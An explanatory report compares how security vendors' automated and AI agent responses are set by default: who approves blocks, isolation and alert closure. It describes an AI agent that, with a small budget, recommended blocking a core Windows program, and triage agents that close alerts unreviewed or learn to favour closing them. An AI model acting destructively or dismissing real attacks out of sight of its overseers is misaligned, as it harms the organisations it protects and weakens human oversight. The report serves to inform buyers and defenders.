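Ison and Traill describe a case from the end of September 2025, when a company was trying out Darktrace's email and identity products. An attacker had got past the second login factor of an Office 365 account by using a fake login page that passed the victim's details to the real one and captured the resulting session. Darktrace first detected the account creating a mail rule with a random name. The rule marked all incoming messages as read and deleted them, probably so the account's owner wouldn't see replies to the attacker's emails.

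The account then sent messages about payments to more than 9,000 outside recipients within an hour. Darktrace detected this too, but the company had not fully enabled the response for email or cloud accounts. For phishing messages sent inside the company, the software suggested locking the malicious link but left that to the security team.

Ison and Traill argue that an active response would probably have ended the sessions and disabled the account when the mail rule appeared. The sequence of events supports them, because the mass mailing came after the rule. But the attacker had probably taken over the account before the trial began, so no setting in Darktrace could have prevented the original theft.

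The case is little evidence of the default, because it is unclear from the post whether the response was off because the company wanted it off or because trials start that way. A company testing a product has good reason to keep it from locking out staff. A trial with the response disabled doesn't show the buyer how often the autonomous mode would interrupt legitimate work.

#### When the blocks ran out

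In January 2026, ransomware encrypted data at a healthcare organization where Darktrace's autonomous response was active. Kelly (2026), in *When Reality Diverges from the Playbook*, attributes the attack to World Leaks, a group that claims to steal data without encrypting it. The software temporarily blocked suspicious connections, but the attack continued after the blocks expired. Darktrace kept applying new blocks as the attack progressed.

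The attacker had been inside the network for about three months. Kelly traces the entry to mid-October 2025, probably through a Fortinet FortiGate firewall. From there the attacker guessed passwords using an administrator account and began running commands on other machines. About a month later the attacker opened a hidden channel out of the network through Cloudflare Tunnel, a legitimate service, and kept using it until January. The attacker began sending data to cloud storage in November and sent more than 80 GB to the service MEGA in late December.

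This is the most informative of Darktrace's published cases about autonomy, because a lack of approval can't explain what went wrong. Kelly's explanation is that attackers often regain the upper hand when temporary measures expire or human teams can't respond quickly enough. That fits the purpose of the blocks, which was to give the customer time to remove the attacker. But Kelly does not state how long each block lasted, which connections it covered or what the customer's staff did in the meantime. The post also does not explain how the hidden channel operated for about two months while the response was active. The feature may have covered only part of the network, or blocked individual connections while the attacker opened others.

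How long an automatic block lasts is also a default setting, and it matters most when nobody is monitoring. Defender can keep a user contained for up to five days. A limit of a few hours protects a company if staff forget to lift a mistaken block, but a block that starts on a Friday night may then expire long before anyone returns to work.

### Competitors that block through other products

Many network detection products analyze a copy of the traffic, so they can detect an attack but can't stop it themselves. They rely on a firewall, an endpoint product or an account directory to block it, and the customer has to set up that connection. Automatic blocking is therefore almost necessarily opt-in.

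The Vectra rows in the table below come from four undated Vectra documents: *Traffic Lockdown*, *Host Lockdown (EDR)*, *Active Directory Account Lockdown* and *Entra ID (Azure AD) Account Lockdown (RUX)*. The Fortinet row comes from the *FortiNDR 7.6.4 Administration Guide* (April 1, 2026), and the Cisco row from instructions Cisco published in March 2025. The sources for ExtraHop are its *Integrate RevealX 360 with CrowdStrike* (April 2025) and its undated description of a package for Cisco customers.

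| Product | Blocking action | What a customer must do before it runs automatically | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectra, via a firewall | Block a device's traffic | Switch on the feature and its automatic mode, and subscribe the firewall to Vectra's list | After 1 to 24 hours |
| Vectra, via an EDR product | Isolate a device | Connect the EDR product and switch on the feature and its automatic mode | After 1 to 72 hours |
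| Vectra, via Active Directory | Disable an account | Connect the directory and switch on the feature and its automatic mode | After 1 to 24 hours |
| Vectra, via Entra ID | End sessions, with the option of disabling the account or resetting its password | Have a Global Administrator consent, and switch on the feature and its automatic mode | A disabled account stays disabled until someone re-enables it |
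| Fortinet FortiNDR | Quarantine a device | Create two profiles and open the receiving product to commands | An operator can undo it |
| Cisco Secure Network Analytics | Quarantine a device | Enable the quarantine function and link it to an alarm | An administrator removes the device from a list |
| ExtraHop, via CrowdStrike | Contain a device | The documented procedure is manual | A person releases it in CrowdStrike |
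| ExtraHop, via Cisco | Quarantine a device | Install a package that sends the command | Not stated |

#### Vectra: two switches and a delay

Each of Vectra's four measures has one switch to enable it and another to make it automatic. With only the first switch on, an analyst can lock a device or account by hand. With both on, Vectra acts whenever a score passes thresholds the customer sets. For example, before Vectra blocks a device at the firewall, the device must reach both a minimum urgency score (from 10 to 100) and a minimum level of importance. Vectra's documentation describes no mode in which the product proposes a lockdown and waits for approval.

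With Vectra, a firewall block can begin more than an hour after the decision to block. Vectra can take up to five minutes to add the device's address to a list, and the firewall then has to fetch that list, which Vectra says firewalls typically do every 5 to 60 minutes. Defender, by comparison, needed about two minutes at QNET. Once the block begins, a FortiGate stops only new connections unless an administrator has changed another setting, so an attacker who is already copying files through an open connection can continue.

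When Vectra disables the payroll clerk's account in Active Directory, it blocks later logins, but an intruder who is already signed in stays signed in. Its Entra ID measure also ends existing sessions. However, Vectra warns that if a company copies its accounts from Active Directory to Entra ID, the next synchronization can overwrite an account's disabled status in the cloud. If a session is stolen, Vectra recommends ending it and resetting the password.

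Vectra also protects important accounts less than Defender does. Its Active Directory measure has no exclusion list, and Vectra suggests a separate rule for handling alerts instead. Its Entra ID measure is more limited for administrators: it can end their sessions but cannot disable their accounts.

#### Fortinet: on by default, once someone has built it

Automatic quarantine in Fortinet's FortiNDR takes more work to set up, and FortiNDR can't quarantine a device until that setup is complete. In the example that uses a FortiGate, an administrator first creates a firewall account that FortiNDR can use to send commands, then writes two short scripts, one to ban an address and one to lift the ban. In FortiNDR, an enforcement profile defines which detections should cause a response, and an automation profile links that enforcement profile to the firewall.

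Fortinet's *config system automation-settings*, an undated command reference, gives the default status of an automation profile as "enable". The default applies only to profiles the customer has created, so it does not mean that Fortinet quarantines devices out of the box.

The choice of detections matters more. Fortinet's categories include malware, known attacks, weak encryption and vulnerable protocols. If a customer selects the last two, FortiNDR could quarantine an old machine for using outdated encryption, even with no attacker involved. The administrator can exempt addresses with an allow list and undo a quarantine from the log.

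FortiNDR can also examine files while a FortiGate firewall holds the download, but this requires separate setup. The administrator chooses whether the firewall blocks malicious files or only monitors them. All of this relies on the firewall being uncompromised. In the World Leaks attack on the healthcare organization, the attacker probably got in through the firewall, and a firewall under the attacker's control might not enforce a ban.

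#### ExtraHop: a button, or a package for Cisco

ExtraHop's RevealX 360 can contain a device through CrowdStrike's endpoint software. This setting is optional, and the customer must also give ExtraHop permission to make changes in CrowdStrike. Turning it on lets analysts contain a device from the page that describes the attack, but does not start automatic containment. ExtraHop's *Contain CrowdStrike devices from a detection* describes a person initiating each containment.

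The integration's page on CrowdStrike's marketplace nevertheless advertises that customers can "auto-contain network-based threats". The two descriptions may be compatible, since ExtraHop tells customers that they can automate quarantine through its programming interface, but then the customer has to build the automation. ExtraHop's package for Cisco customers is closer to what that page advertises. Once a customer installs it, a high-risk detection triggers a command that quarantines the device without further approval.

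#### Cisco: off by default, then quick to quarantine

Of these companies, Cisco states its default most clearly. Its Secure Network Analytics detects unusual traffic and sends the quarantine command to Identity Services Engine, the product that controls which devices may join the network. That product's quarantine function, Adaptive Network Control, "is disabled by default", according to Cisco's 2025 instructions. It becomes available when an administrator enables pxGrid, a channel that Cisco's products use to exchange data, and then stays on until somebody turns it off.

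To quarantine a device, the administrator must also create a quarantine policy, attach it to an alarm as a response, and write an access rule that shuts out quarantined devices. In Cisco's example, the alarm goes off when a computer looks up internet addresses through an outside server instead of the company's own. Cisco tested this by changing one setting on a lab computer, which then lost its network access. An employee who changed the same setting to fix a slow connection would also lose access.

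One customer seems to have run into the broader version of this problem. In an undated, unanswered post on Cisco's forum, *(SNA) Changing Actions associated to Rules within Response Mangagement*, the user saul-russell wrote that their team had recently connected the two products and that alarms at the default thresholds were now quarantining devices in the production network. The user had tried to change the response attached to the rules but could not edit them, despite having the main administrator role. This is a single report, and a setup mistake may have been the cause. If it is accurate, the team had opted in to automatic quarantine, but Cisco's default thresholds still determined which machines lost their connection.

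## Response agents that wait for customer rules: CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks

CrowdStrike's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC* says that Charlotte AI, the AI analyst in the company's Falcon platform, "does not take automated response actions by default". The product page is undated but mentions CrowdStrike's September 2026 conference. The customer first has to choose which actions may run and under what conditions. If a customer had only switched Charlotte AI on, the intruder in the payroll clerk's account would still be signed in at 3:05 a.m.

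SentinelOne describes its agent, Purple AI, similarly. Palo Alto Networks is a partial exception. New customers of its Cortex XSIAM platform since May 31, 2026 get playbooks that start without any setup, although the company says these wait for approval before any sensitive action.

### Malware prevention has its own settings

All three vendors also sell endpoint software that prevents malware, a much older function. The software checks a file when it arrives on a computer or starts running, and can block or quarantine it. It follows a policy that an administrator assigns to the computer, and doesn't need an agent or a workflow.

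*CrowdStrike Falcon 3.0.0*, Cyware's guide to connecting its products with CrowdStrike's, shows that Falcon customers assign prevention policies to groups of computers. The Falcon software on the computer can act before any agent does. In *Initial Experiences with CrowdStrike Agents in AgentWorks*, a practitioner's account from 2026, Yovanovich suggests building an agent for downloads that this software has not quarantined.

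CrowdStrike's statement about Charlotte AI therefore doesn't cover Falcon as a whole. A laptop with prevention switched on could quarantine a malicious attachment with nobody on shift and no workflow set up. It is unclear how much of this prevention is on at delivery for any of the three vendors, so a buyer should ask about it separately. Prevention would not help in the clerk's case, because the visitor signed in with the right password and needed no malware.

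### What CrowdStrike's product names cover

CrowdStrike's Agentic Response has the most misleading name, because it investigates attacks but does not isolate devices or disable accounts. CrowdStrike (2025) announced it in April 2025 as a tool that generates and answers the questions an experienced analyst would ask, such as how the attack began and whether the attacker reached other machines. The analyst can prompt it for further questions.

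Those actions run through workflows. CrowdStrike's *Fusion SOAR* describes the engine, which starts a workflow on a schedule, on demand or when Falcon detects something, then checks conditions and sends commands. CrowdStrike's *How Charlotte AI AgentWorks Fuels Security's Agentic Ecosystem* (2026) explains that the other parts supply agents to these workflows or bring the building tools together.

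| Part | What it does | Effect on devices and accounts as delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Response | Asks and answers investigative questions | None |
| Prebuilt agents | Produce information, summaries and recommendations | None |
| AgentWorks | Lets customers build agents by describing the job in plain language | None until a customer gives an agent an action |
| Fusion SOAR | Runs workflows | Depends on the workflows that are switched on |
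| Charlotte Agentic SOAR | Combines agents, workflows and custom apps in one workspace | Depends on the workflows that are switched on |

The customer can require approval in two places. In Agentic SOAR, the customer sets each workflow's level of autonomy, from human approval to fully autonomous execution, according to CrowdStrike's *Orchestrate the agentic security workforce*. In AgentWorks, the customer chooses which of an agent's actions run automatically and which a person must review first. CrowdStrike calls this arrangement bounded autonomy, which its 2025 data sheet *Charlotte AI* defines as users deciding "what gets automated, when, and under what conditions".

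CrowdStrike also writes that any action affecting a customer's environment requires "explicit configuration and approval by an authorized member of the security team". This approval can evidently be given once, when somebody configures the workflow, rather than before each action, since according to the same page, customers can set actions to run autonomously.

It is less clear whether some of the newer agents act without approval. CrowdStrike's *Unleash mission-ready agents* describes nearly all of the prebuilt agents as analyzing, summarizing or recommending, but it describes the Recon agents, which look for leaked passwords and other risks outside the company, as also acting on what they find. In its September 2026 announcement, CrowdStrike (2026) wrote only that they recommend actions. That month the company also released a preview in which several agents investigate an attack together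 and give a verdict with "staged response actions", according to a press release (CrowdStrike, 2026). The press release does not define the term, but it probably means that the actions are ready for an analyst to start, which would fit the stated default.

### One alert, from trigger to isolation

Suppose a document on the payroll clerk's laptop starts a hidden script, and Falcon raises an alert. A customer that wants an automatic response could build a workflow with four steps:

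1. The alert triggers the workflow, if it passes a filter for severity.
2. A language model examines the alert. The customer has chosen the model, written its instructions, selected the data it may use and set the form of its answer, in this case a verdict and a confidence score.
3. A condition checks the answer. The workflow continues only if the verdict is a real attack and the confidence is, say, at least 90%.
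4. Falcon contains the laptop, which can then reach only CrowdStrike's cloud and any addresses that the customer has listed as exceptions.

CrowdStrike calls the last step containing the host, but its effect is close to what Microsoft calls isolation.

In this form, the workflow runs without human approval. zamrintech's *How to Automatically Contain High-Severity Threats in CrowdStrike Falcon Using Fusion Workflows*, a third-party guide, shows an even simpler version, which contains the device when an alert's severity is high or critical and then notifies staff by email.

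The customer can make the workflow wait by adding a step called Request Human Input between the condition and the containment. CrowdStrike introduced the step in April 2023, saying that many teams were reluctant to automate responses because of false alarms and because they distrusted automation in general (CrowdStrike, 2023). In the company's example, a chief information officer doesn't want the software to cut off executives' devices by mistake, so the security team tags those devices "VIP" and adds an approval step for them. The approver gets a Slack message with the alert's details and a link, and can approve, decline or escalate to a more senior analyst, who can only approve or decline.

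The approver has 50 minutes to respond. In September 2026, more recently than the example, CrowdStrike put the average breakout time, the time an attacker takes to move from the first machine to another, at 29 minutes. An average attacker on an executive's laptop could reach another machine before the approver's deadline. The example also doesn't cover what the workflow does if nobody answers. The team in the example still contains ordinary devices automatically, without an approver to catch mistakes.

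CrowdStrike supplies the engine, models and containment command, but the customer must decide on the filter, instructions, threshold and approval step, and then turn the workflow on. CrowdStrike's *How to Scale SOC Automation with Falcon Fusion SOAR* describes an agent that drafts a workflow from a plain-language request, and a way to test the workflow before it goes live. The company also offers pre-built playbooks. It is unclear whether any of them are active at delivery, though the workflow in the 2023 example ran only after somebody had turned it on.

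#### What one builder found

Yovanovich spent several weeks connecting a custom AgentWorks agent to a Fusion workflow for an organization that manages many separate Falcon environments. His workflow followed the same pattern of trigger, agent, condition and action, but it closed or escalated tickets instead of isolating computers. Two of the problems he ran into would matter more in a workflow that isolates computers.

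The first was that the workflow could keep running an old version of the agent. Once Yovanovich changed the structure of the agent's input or output, existing workflows stopped receiving updates, and the interface did not show this. He confirmed it by adding a marker phrase to the agent's instructions. The phrase appeared in a new workflow's output but not in the old one's. An administrator who tightened the rules for isolating a computer could therefore publish the change while the old rules stayed in force. Yovanovich says this may be documented behavior he had not come across, and his fix is to build a new workflow after any such change.

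The second problem came from limiting the agent's budget. CrowdStrike charges for agents in credits. Given an alert about disguised malware, a run with a small budget recommended blocking cmd.exe, a standard part of Windows, throughout the environment. Yovanovich says this would have broken every machine. Runs with larger budgets on the same alert identified the program and warned against blocking it. The mistake did no harm because the agent could only make recommendations.

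Yovanovich concludes that builders should have the agent return a verdict and the workflow take the action, without giving the agent the power to change anything. Staff can then see why something happened and automate one environment at a time. This is one person's experience with a new product, but his tests are specific enough for other customers to repeat.

The budget also limits how often such a workflow can respond. At his figures of 0.25 to 2.5 credits a run, a monthly allowance of 50 credits covers 20 to 200 alerts. One of his runs used all 12 credits available to it and ended with an error instead of a verdict. He advises passing the alert to a person if the agent's answer is missing or unreadable.

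### SentinelOne: automatic investigation, optional response

SentinelOne opened Purple AI Agentic Investigation to all its EDR customers on June 17, 2026. The feature is off until an administrator turns it on with one click. Purple AI then investigates every new endpoint alert that SentinelOne's software flags as both critical and malicious, according to SentinelOne's blog post *The Agentic SOC* (2026). Purple AI collects evidence from devices, accounts and cloud services, builds a timeline and labels the alert a true positive, a false positive or unknown.

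Press coverage of the launch suggests that Purple AI also stops the attack. SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne turns Purple AI loose to investigate threats on its own* (2026) reported that it reaches a conclusion and "moves to shut the threat down". Mitchell (2026), in *SentinelOne opens Purple AI investigation to all customers*, wrote that it responds without waiting for a human analyst. SentinelOne was more cautious in its own post, writing "Investigations run autonomously. Response stays on your terms." A vendor has little reason to understate its product at launch, so the articles probably describe what customers can set up, not what Purple AI does when first turned on.

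In a November 2025 preview, SentinelOne wrote that Purple AI would determine response actions "for human execution". SentinelOne also caps the number of investigations that start automatically each day, according to MSSP Alert, so some alerts might wait for an analyst during a large attack.

The actions run through Hyperautomation, SentinelOne's counterpart to Fusion. *Singularity Hyperautomation*, an undated SentinelOne product page, advertises more than 130 workflow templates and workflows that can isolate endpoints as soon as an alert fires. Customers can add steps that ask staff for approval by email or in a messaging app.

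With these products, the alert on the clerk's laptop would start an investigation if an administrator had activated the feature. A Hyperautomation workflow would then retrieve the report and pass it to an LLM Action, a step in which a language model reads the findings and selects a Snippet. A Snippet is a block of response steps that the team has built and saved, such as isolating a computer and notifying the help desk. The workflow would run the Snippet immediately unless the customer had put an approval step before it.

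In an LLM Action, the model chooses the response, but only from Snippets the customer has made available. This gives the model more influence than in the CrowdStrike example, where it returns a verdict and a fixed condition determines what follows. In August 2026, SentinelOne expected to make these workflow features generally available later that quarter.

The customer has to activate the investigations, build or adapt the workflow, prepare the Snippets and decide which steps need a person's approval. It is unclear whether the templates are off by default, and whether those that isolate computers already include an approval step. SentinelOne promises that "nothing fires outside the guardrails your team defines", but a guardrail can be either a standing approval or a request for approval before each action.

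### Palo Alto Networks: approval comes built in

AgentiX is part of Cortex XSIAM, Palo Alto Networks' main platform for SOCs, according to CRN Asia's *Palo Alto Networks unveils AgentiX automation platform*. The announcement of AgentiX did not specify whether human approval is on by default, but the public documentation for XSIAM does for that product. Palo Alto Networks' *Manage actions* describes more than 50 ready-made actions for agents. The company has marked those that change something in the customer's systems as sensitive, such as isolating an endpoint or revoking a user's access. An agent needs a person's approval each time before taking a sensitive action.

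XSIAM has several assistants and kinds of automation, with different defaults. The table draws on three undated Palo Alto Networks documents (*Agentic AI in Cortex XSIAM*, *Agentic Response (Preview)* and *Autonomous playbooks*) and the company's May 2026 blog post, *Unveiling Autonomous Playbooks*.

| Function | As delivered | Sensitive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex Assistant, which answers questions | On | Recommends responses |
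| Agentic Assistant, whose agents plan and act at a user's request | Off; an administrator enables it | Wait for approval |
| Agentic Response, in which a rule starts an agent | Off; the customer must request access to the preview | Wait for approval |
| Autonomous Playbooks | On for customer accounts created on or after May 31, 2026 | Wait for approval |

Unlike CrowdStrike's product of the same name, Palo Alto Networks' Agentic Response uses an agent that can act. To use it for the alert on the clerk's laptop, the customer writes a rule that starts an agent when the platform creates an issue of critical severity, following the when-if-then format in *Automation in Cortex XSIAM*. The customer also selects the agent and writes its prompt. By default, the agent can see only basic details such as the issue's name, description and severity, and the customer has to link any further data to the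 prompt.

The agent then plans and carries out its investigation alone. If it decides to isolate the laptop, it pauses and creates a task for the security team. The request also appears in the team's shared conversation with the agent. The laptop stays connected until a user with the right permission approves the request.

A customer that doesn't want to wait can select "Mark as non-sensitive" in the isolation action's menu. Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Assistant security* states that sensitive actions never run automatically, but this applies only while the action is marked as sensitive. The sensitive mark is set on the action itself, so removing it probably affects every agent that can use that action. This is similar to the wildcard grants that AWS advises against.

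Customers can also create their own actions from scripts and commands, and they decide which of these to mark as requiring approval. If an administrator writes a script that isolates computers and leaves it unmarked, an agent can run it without asking. If a customer forgets about approval, XSIAM's agent still waits before using a ready-made action to isolate a computer, whereas a CrowdStrike Fusion workflow isolates it without asking.

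#### Playbooks that the vendor maintains

Autonomous Playbooks need no such preparation. Palo Alto Networks writes the playbooks and the rules that trigger them, and both are active when a new customer starts using XSIAM. Existing customers can request the feature through support. The playbooks handle alerts from Cortex Analytics, the platform's detection engine, in 13 areas that include Active Directory, Microsoft Exchange and computers running Windows, macOS or Linux. Runs beyond 100 an hour may be delayed.

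According to the May 2026 post, a playbook highlights any "sensitive or impactful" action for an analyst to approve instead of executing it automatically. The post does not list the actions that run without approval. Palo Alto Networks' *Manage autonomous playbooks* says customers can check each playbook's Potential Response section, which shows its important commands and flags those that need approval. Some commands in that section may run without approval, since the flag would be unnecessary if all of them needed it. Commands to an outside product work only if the customer has connected that product.

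Palo Alto Networks' older playbooks give customers finer control. The *Containment Plan* playbook can isolate a computer, disable an account, quarantine a file, block addresses and other signs of an attack, or end a user's Okta session. Customers turn each action on or off in the playbook's settings, according to the company's *XSIAM Alert handling Playbooks*. The document also describes a recovery playbook that reconnects computers and restores quarantined files. The default for each setting is not established.

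Customers cannot edit an autonomous playbook, but they can disable it or its rule, or exempt certain assets through an exclusion policy. They can also write their own rule for the same alerts. XSIAM runs only the first matching rule, so the customer's rule takes effect if it is higher in the list.

Palo Alto Networks' *Manage autonomous automation rules* confirms that new playbooks and rules are enabled by default. A customer that accepts the feature once also accepts later additions, as with attack disruption in Microsoft Defender, but sensitive actions in XSIAM still need a person's approval.

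An administrator who turns the whole feature off and later back on should check the rules again. Palo Alto Networks' *Enable autonomous playbooks* warns that turning the feature back on reactivates rules the customer had disabled individually. If the customer had moved the vendor's block of rules, it also returns to the top of the list, where it would take precedence over the customer's own rules. According to the page on managing the rules, the block's default position is the end of the list, so the two pages conflict on which rule would run.

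## Triage agents that close alerts

The agent in Palo Alto Networks' XSIAM needs a person's approval before it isolates a laptop. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent closes alerts without approval once an administrator has set it up. An analyst can reopen a closed alert, but a team with more open alerts than it can review is unlikely to check the closed ones.

Suppose the intruder in the payroll clerk's account emails a fake invoice to a colleague, who reports it as suspicious. If a triage agent wrongly classifies the email as harmless and closes the alert, no analyst reads it, nobody resets the clerk's password, and the intruder keeps access to the account. If the agent had left the alert open, it would still be in the queue in the morning. Another tool may catch the intruder later.

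The case for letting agents close alerts is that most alerts are harmless. Microsoft took a random sample of 93 emails that its employees had reported, and experts judged 82 harmless. Without an agent to close the harmless ones, analysts have to read all 93 to find the other 11.

### Microsoft: one decision per alert type

The agent began as the Phishing Triage Agent, which handled only emails that employees reported as suspicious. In *Microsoft Ignite 2025*, Pinkston (2025) announced its general release on November 18, 2025, eight months after Microsoft introduced it. Microsoft has since renamed it and extended it to other alerts. The table shows what it covered in May 2026, according to Microsoft.

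| Alert type | What it covers | Release stage |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Messages that users report as malware or phishing | General release |
| Identity | Password spraying (trying a few common passwords on many accounts), accounts compromised that way, and mail rules that suggest payment fraud | Preview |
| Cloud | More than 50 alerts, many of them about containers (isolated packages of software), such as signs of cryptocurrency mining | Preview |

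The clerk's 3 a.m. login from a new country matches none of these, so the agent would not have acted on that alert. If the intruder had then created a mail rule to hide replies, the agent could have received the resulting alert, provided the company had selected identity alerts.

The agent is opt-in. Someone with the Security Administrator role has to run a setup wizard, choose the alert types, and give the agent an identity and permissions. In March 2026, Microsoft (2026) wrote that two of its large business subscriptions, Microsoft 365 E5 and E7, now include Security Copilot, the AI service that the agent runs on. Many companies can therefore switch the agent on without a separate purchase.

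After setup, the agent starts by itself whenever a matching alert appears. It assigns the alert to itself and adds an "Agent" tag to the incident. For a reported email, it analyzes the text, opens links and attachments in a safe environment, examines screenshots, and compares the results with threat intelligence and the customer's own security data, according to Microsoft's earlier documentation. It then reaches one of two verdicts:

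- **False positive:** the agent classifies the alert as a false alarm and resolves it, which is Microsoft's term for closing.
- **True positive:** the agent classifies the alert as a real attack and leaves the incident open for an analyst.

In both cases, the agent adds a written explanation and a diagram of the steps it took. An analyst can filter the queue by the agent's tag and check its work, but the process doesn't require it.

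According to Microsoft's list of settings, an administrator can deselect an alert type, pause the agent or remove it. The list doesn't include an option for the agent to judge alerts but leave closing them to an analyst. Selecting an alert type therefore amounts to approving in advance the closure of every alert of that type that the agent judges false.

Companies that relied on Defender's built-in rule for user-reported emails have more alerts left open once they use the agent. The rule automatically resolves alerts about these emails, whatever they contain. The agent skips resolved alerts, so its setup disables built-in rules of this kind, and the administrator has to disable any custom ones. A company that later removes the agent should check which of these rules are on.

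### How a correction becomes a lesson

Analysts can correct the agent, and it can store a correction for use in similar cases. As of May 2026, this worked only for email alerts. Storing a correction takes several deliberate steps, and changing a verdict is not enough on its own.

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Change the classification and write down the reason | An analyst |
| Select "Use this feedback to teach the agent" | An analyst |
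| Turn the reason into a lesson, and check that it is relevant and doesn't conflict with earlier feedback | The agent |
| Compare the lesson with what the analyst meant, and save it | An analyst |
| Apply the lesson to similar emails | The agent, without asking |
| Withdraw the lesson | A Security Administrator |

If the analyst skips the second step, Defender keeps the feedback only as a record. The analyst can give feedback once per alert, and can classify the email only as phishing or as not malicious. When a lesson matches a new email, the agent treats it as supporting evidence and doesn't base its verdict on the lesson alone.

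Microsoft recommends that analysts give the agent specific feedback. One of its examples of good feedback is that any email claiming to be from a benefits provider must come from a particular address. An example of bad feedback is that an email is legitimate if its subject line has a positive tone. But even specific feedback can help an attacker who takes over a supplier's mailbox, if an analyst has taught the agent that invoices from that supplier are genuine.

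An analyst with the same permissions as the agent can teach it a lesson, which takes effect without anyone else's approval. Only a Security Administrator can reject a lesson, so an analyst who saves a bad one may have to wait for an administrator to withdraw it. In the meantime, the agent will apply it to new emails.

The corrections that the agent learns from are also likely to favor closing alerts. Analysts mostly see the alerts it left open, so they will mostly correct it for leaving false alarms open and seldom for closing a real attack. Over time this could make the agent quicker to close alerts, unless the team regularly rereads a sample of the closed ones.

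Microsoft's triage agent for insider risk, which examines suspicious activity by a company's own staff, does not learn this way. Feedback goes to Microsoft and does not enter the agent's memory, according to a late 2025 Microsoft notice. Correcting the agent will therefore probably not change how it treats the next similar alert.

### Wider coverage since May 2026

In November 2026 Microsoft released Perception, which coordinates several security agents. Four agents for defending against attacks were generally available, according to *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026). One is a triage agent, according to *Microsoft Perception è ora generalmente disponibile* (Spcnet.it, 2026).

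Microsoft (2026) announced that this agent can handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue. According to Spcnet.it, the figure comes from Microsoft's analysis of roughly 8 million real alerts. It measures the share of alerts on which the agent can reach a verdict, not how many of those verdicts are right.

Customers can set up triggers that start Perception's triage agent automatically, and the agent can also work on alerts from some other vendors' products. Microsoft says analysts review the agent's evidence and act on it, and security teams approve "critical actions". It is unclear whether closing an alert counts as critical, or whether this agent closes false alarms by itself as the Security Alert Triage Agent does. A customer moving to Perception should check this before setting up a trigger.

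The agent that triages alerts about possible data leaks has a wider default scope. According to an undated Microsoft page, it starts work 30 to 60 minutes after setup and covers alerts from the past 30 days across all of the customer's data loss policies. The customer decides whether to set it up, but an administrator who wants a narrow trial has to change the scope.

An agent can also leave alerts open but rank them so low that nobody reads them. In its March 2026 post, Microsoft described a telecommunications company that used the data-leak agent on more than 40,000 alerts in 90 days. The agent picked out the 10% it rated most critical and ranked the other 36,000 or so, about 400 a day, lower. Microsoft does not say whether anyone read those. If nobody did, leaving them open had much the same effect as closing them.

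### CrowdStrike and Google

CrowdStrike released Charlotte AI Detection Triage in February 2025. CrowdStrike (2025) said at launch that the tool evaluates each new endpoint detection without waiting for an analyst to ask. It gives each detection a priority, a verdict of true or false positive, and a recommended action. It is not established whether the tool is active as soon as a customer has Charlotte AI.

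CrowdStrike's accounts differ on whether Charlotte AI closes alerts. Its launch press release credits Charlotte AI with "filtering out false positives and closing low-risk alerts". The launch blog post mentions only the verdict and the recommendation, and adds that analysts can automate further actions with Fusion, the workflow engine. Both accounts could be accurate if a workflow closes the alerts, much as Yovanovich's workflow closed or escalated tickets based on an agent's answer. In that case, a customer who doesn't build that step would still get the verdicts, but alerts would not be closed automatically. However, CrowdStrike does not describe a separate switch for closing alerts, and its statement that Charlotte AI takes no automated "response actions" by default may not cover closing an alert.

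Google announced an alert triage agent for Google Security Operations, its platform for security operations centers, in April 2025. Google said the agent investigates an alert, gathers evidence and recommends a verdict, with a record of how it reached that verdict. It is unclear whether the current version starts by itself, whether it can also close alerts, and how often it is right.

### 98% right and no attacks found

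CrowdStrike advertises "over 98% accuracy" for Detection Triage. A footnote in the press release defines this as the share of Detection Triage's decisions that match those of analysts at Falcon Complete, the CrowdStrike service that monitors customers' systems. In the blog post, CrowdStrike more precisely calls it an agreement rate.

Agreement with experienced analysts is useful to know, but it is a limited measure of accuracy. If the analysts and the software both wrongly dismiss an attack, the comparison counts the decision as correct. CrowdStrike also trained Charlotte AI on millions of triage decisions by this same team, so the software may have learned the team's blind spots. A single percentage also combines results for harmless alerts and real attacks, which can hide a large difference between the two.

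Two hypothetical agents each triage the same 1,000 alerts, of which 20 are real attacks. Agent A closes every alert without looking at it. Agent B examines them and finds 18 of the attacks, but also leaves 40 harmless alerts open.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless alerts closed | 980 of 980 | 940 of 980 |
| Attacks left open for an analyst | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 980, or 98% | 958, or 95.8% |
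| Attacks missed | 20, or 100% | 2, or 10% |

The useless agent has the highest overall accuracy because 98% of alerts are harmless, and an agent can score 98% by calling every alert harmless. The share of "harmless" verdicts that are correct is an equally poor guide. Agent A's "harmless" verdicts are correct 98% of the time because so few alerts are attacks.

The two agents differ in their missed-attack rate, which is the share of all attacks that an agent closed. Researchers usually report its complement, recall, which is the share of attacks the agent found. Recall is 90% for Agent B and zero for Agent A. Customers can't work out either rate from overall accuracy, so a vendor has to publish one of them separately.

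CrowdStrike's announcements do not break down the disagreements between its software and the analysts by type, but they do allow a rough estimate of how many a customer might see. CrowdStrike calculated its claim of more than 40 hours saved per week by multiplying the average number of alerts by five minutes, which implies at least 480 alerts a week. If the software disagreed with the analysts on 2% of them, that would be about ten alerts a week. The published figure does not distinguish between harmless alerts left open, which would take less than an hour to review if they made up all ten, and attacks that the software labelled false, which could be very expensive.

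### Microsoft's trial with 167 analysts

Microsoft has published a rate of missed phishing attacks. It appears in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which tested how the agent affects the people who work with it. Bono works for Microsoft, and the trial took place before the agent's general release.

Bono recruited 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft and gave each of them 25 emails to classify as malicious or not, drawn from the 93 that the company's employees had reported. One group saw the agent's verdict and explanation for each email, with the emails it had flagged at the top of the list. A second group saw the emails in the same order but did not know that an AI was involved. The control group got the emails in random order and no help.

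The agent classified all 93 emails correctly, but only 11 were malicious, which is too few to measure its detection rate precisely. An agent that catches 80% of attacks would catch all 11 about 9% of the time. Microsoft's internal measurements on much larger samples were close to 80% for both recall (the share of malicious emails that the agent flags) and precision (the share of flagged emails that are malicious).

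Bono had to plant mistakes to see how analysts respond to them. He took real phishing emails, changed the agent's verdict to "not malicious" and added a plausible explanation borrowed from a harmless message. He did the reverse with some harmless emails. Each analyst got one email of each kind.

| Emails | Analysts who saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that the agent flagged | 88% recognized them | 82% recognized them |
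| Harmless emails that the agent cleared | 86% cleared them too | 65% cleared them |
| Harmless emails with a planted "malicious" verdict | 54% took them for attacks | 48% took them for attacks |
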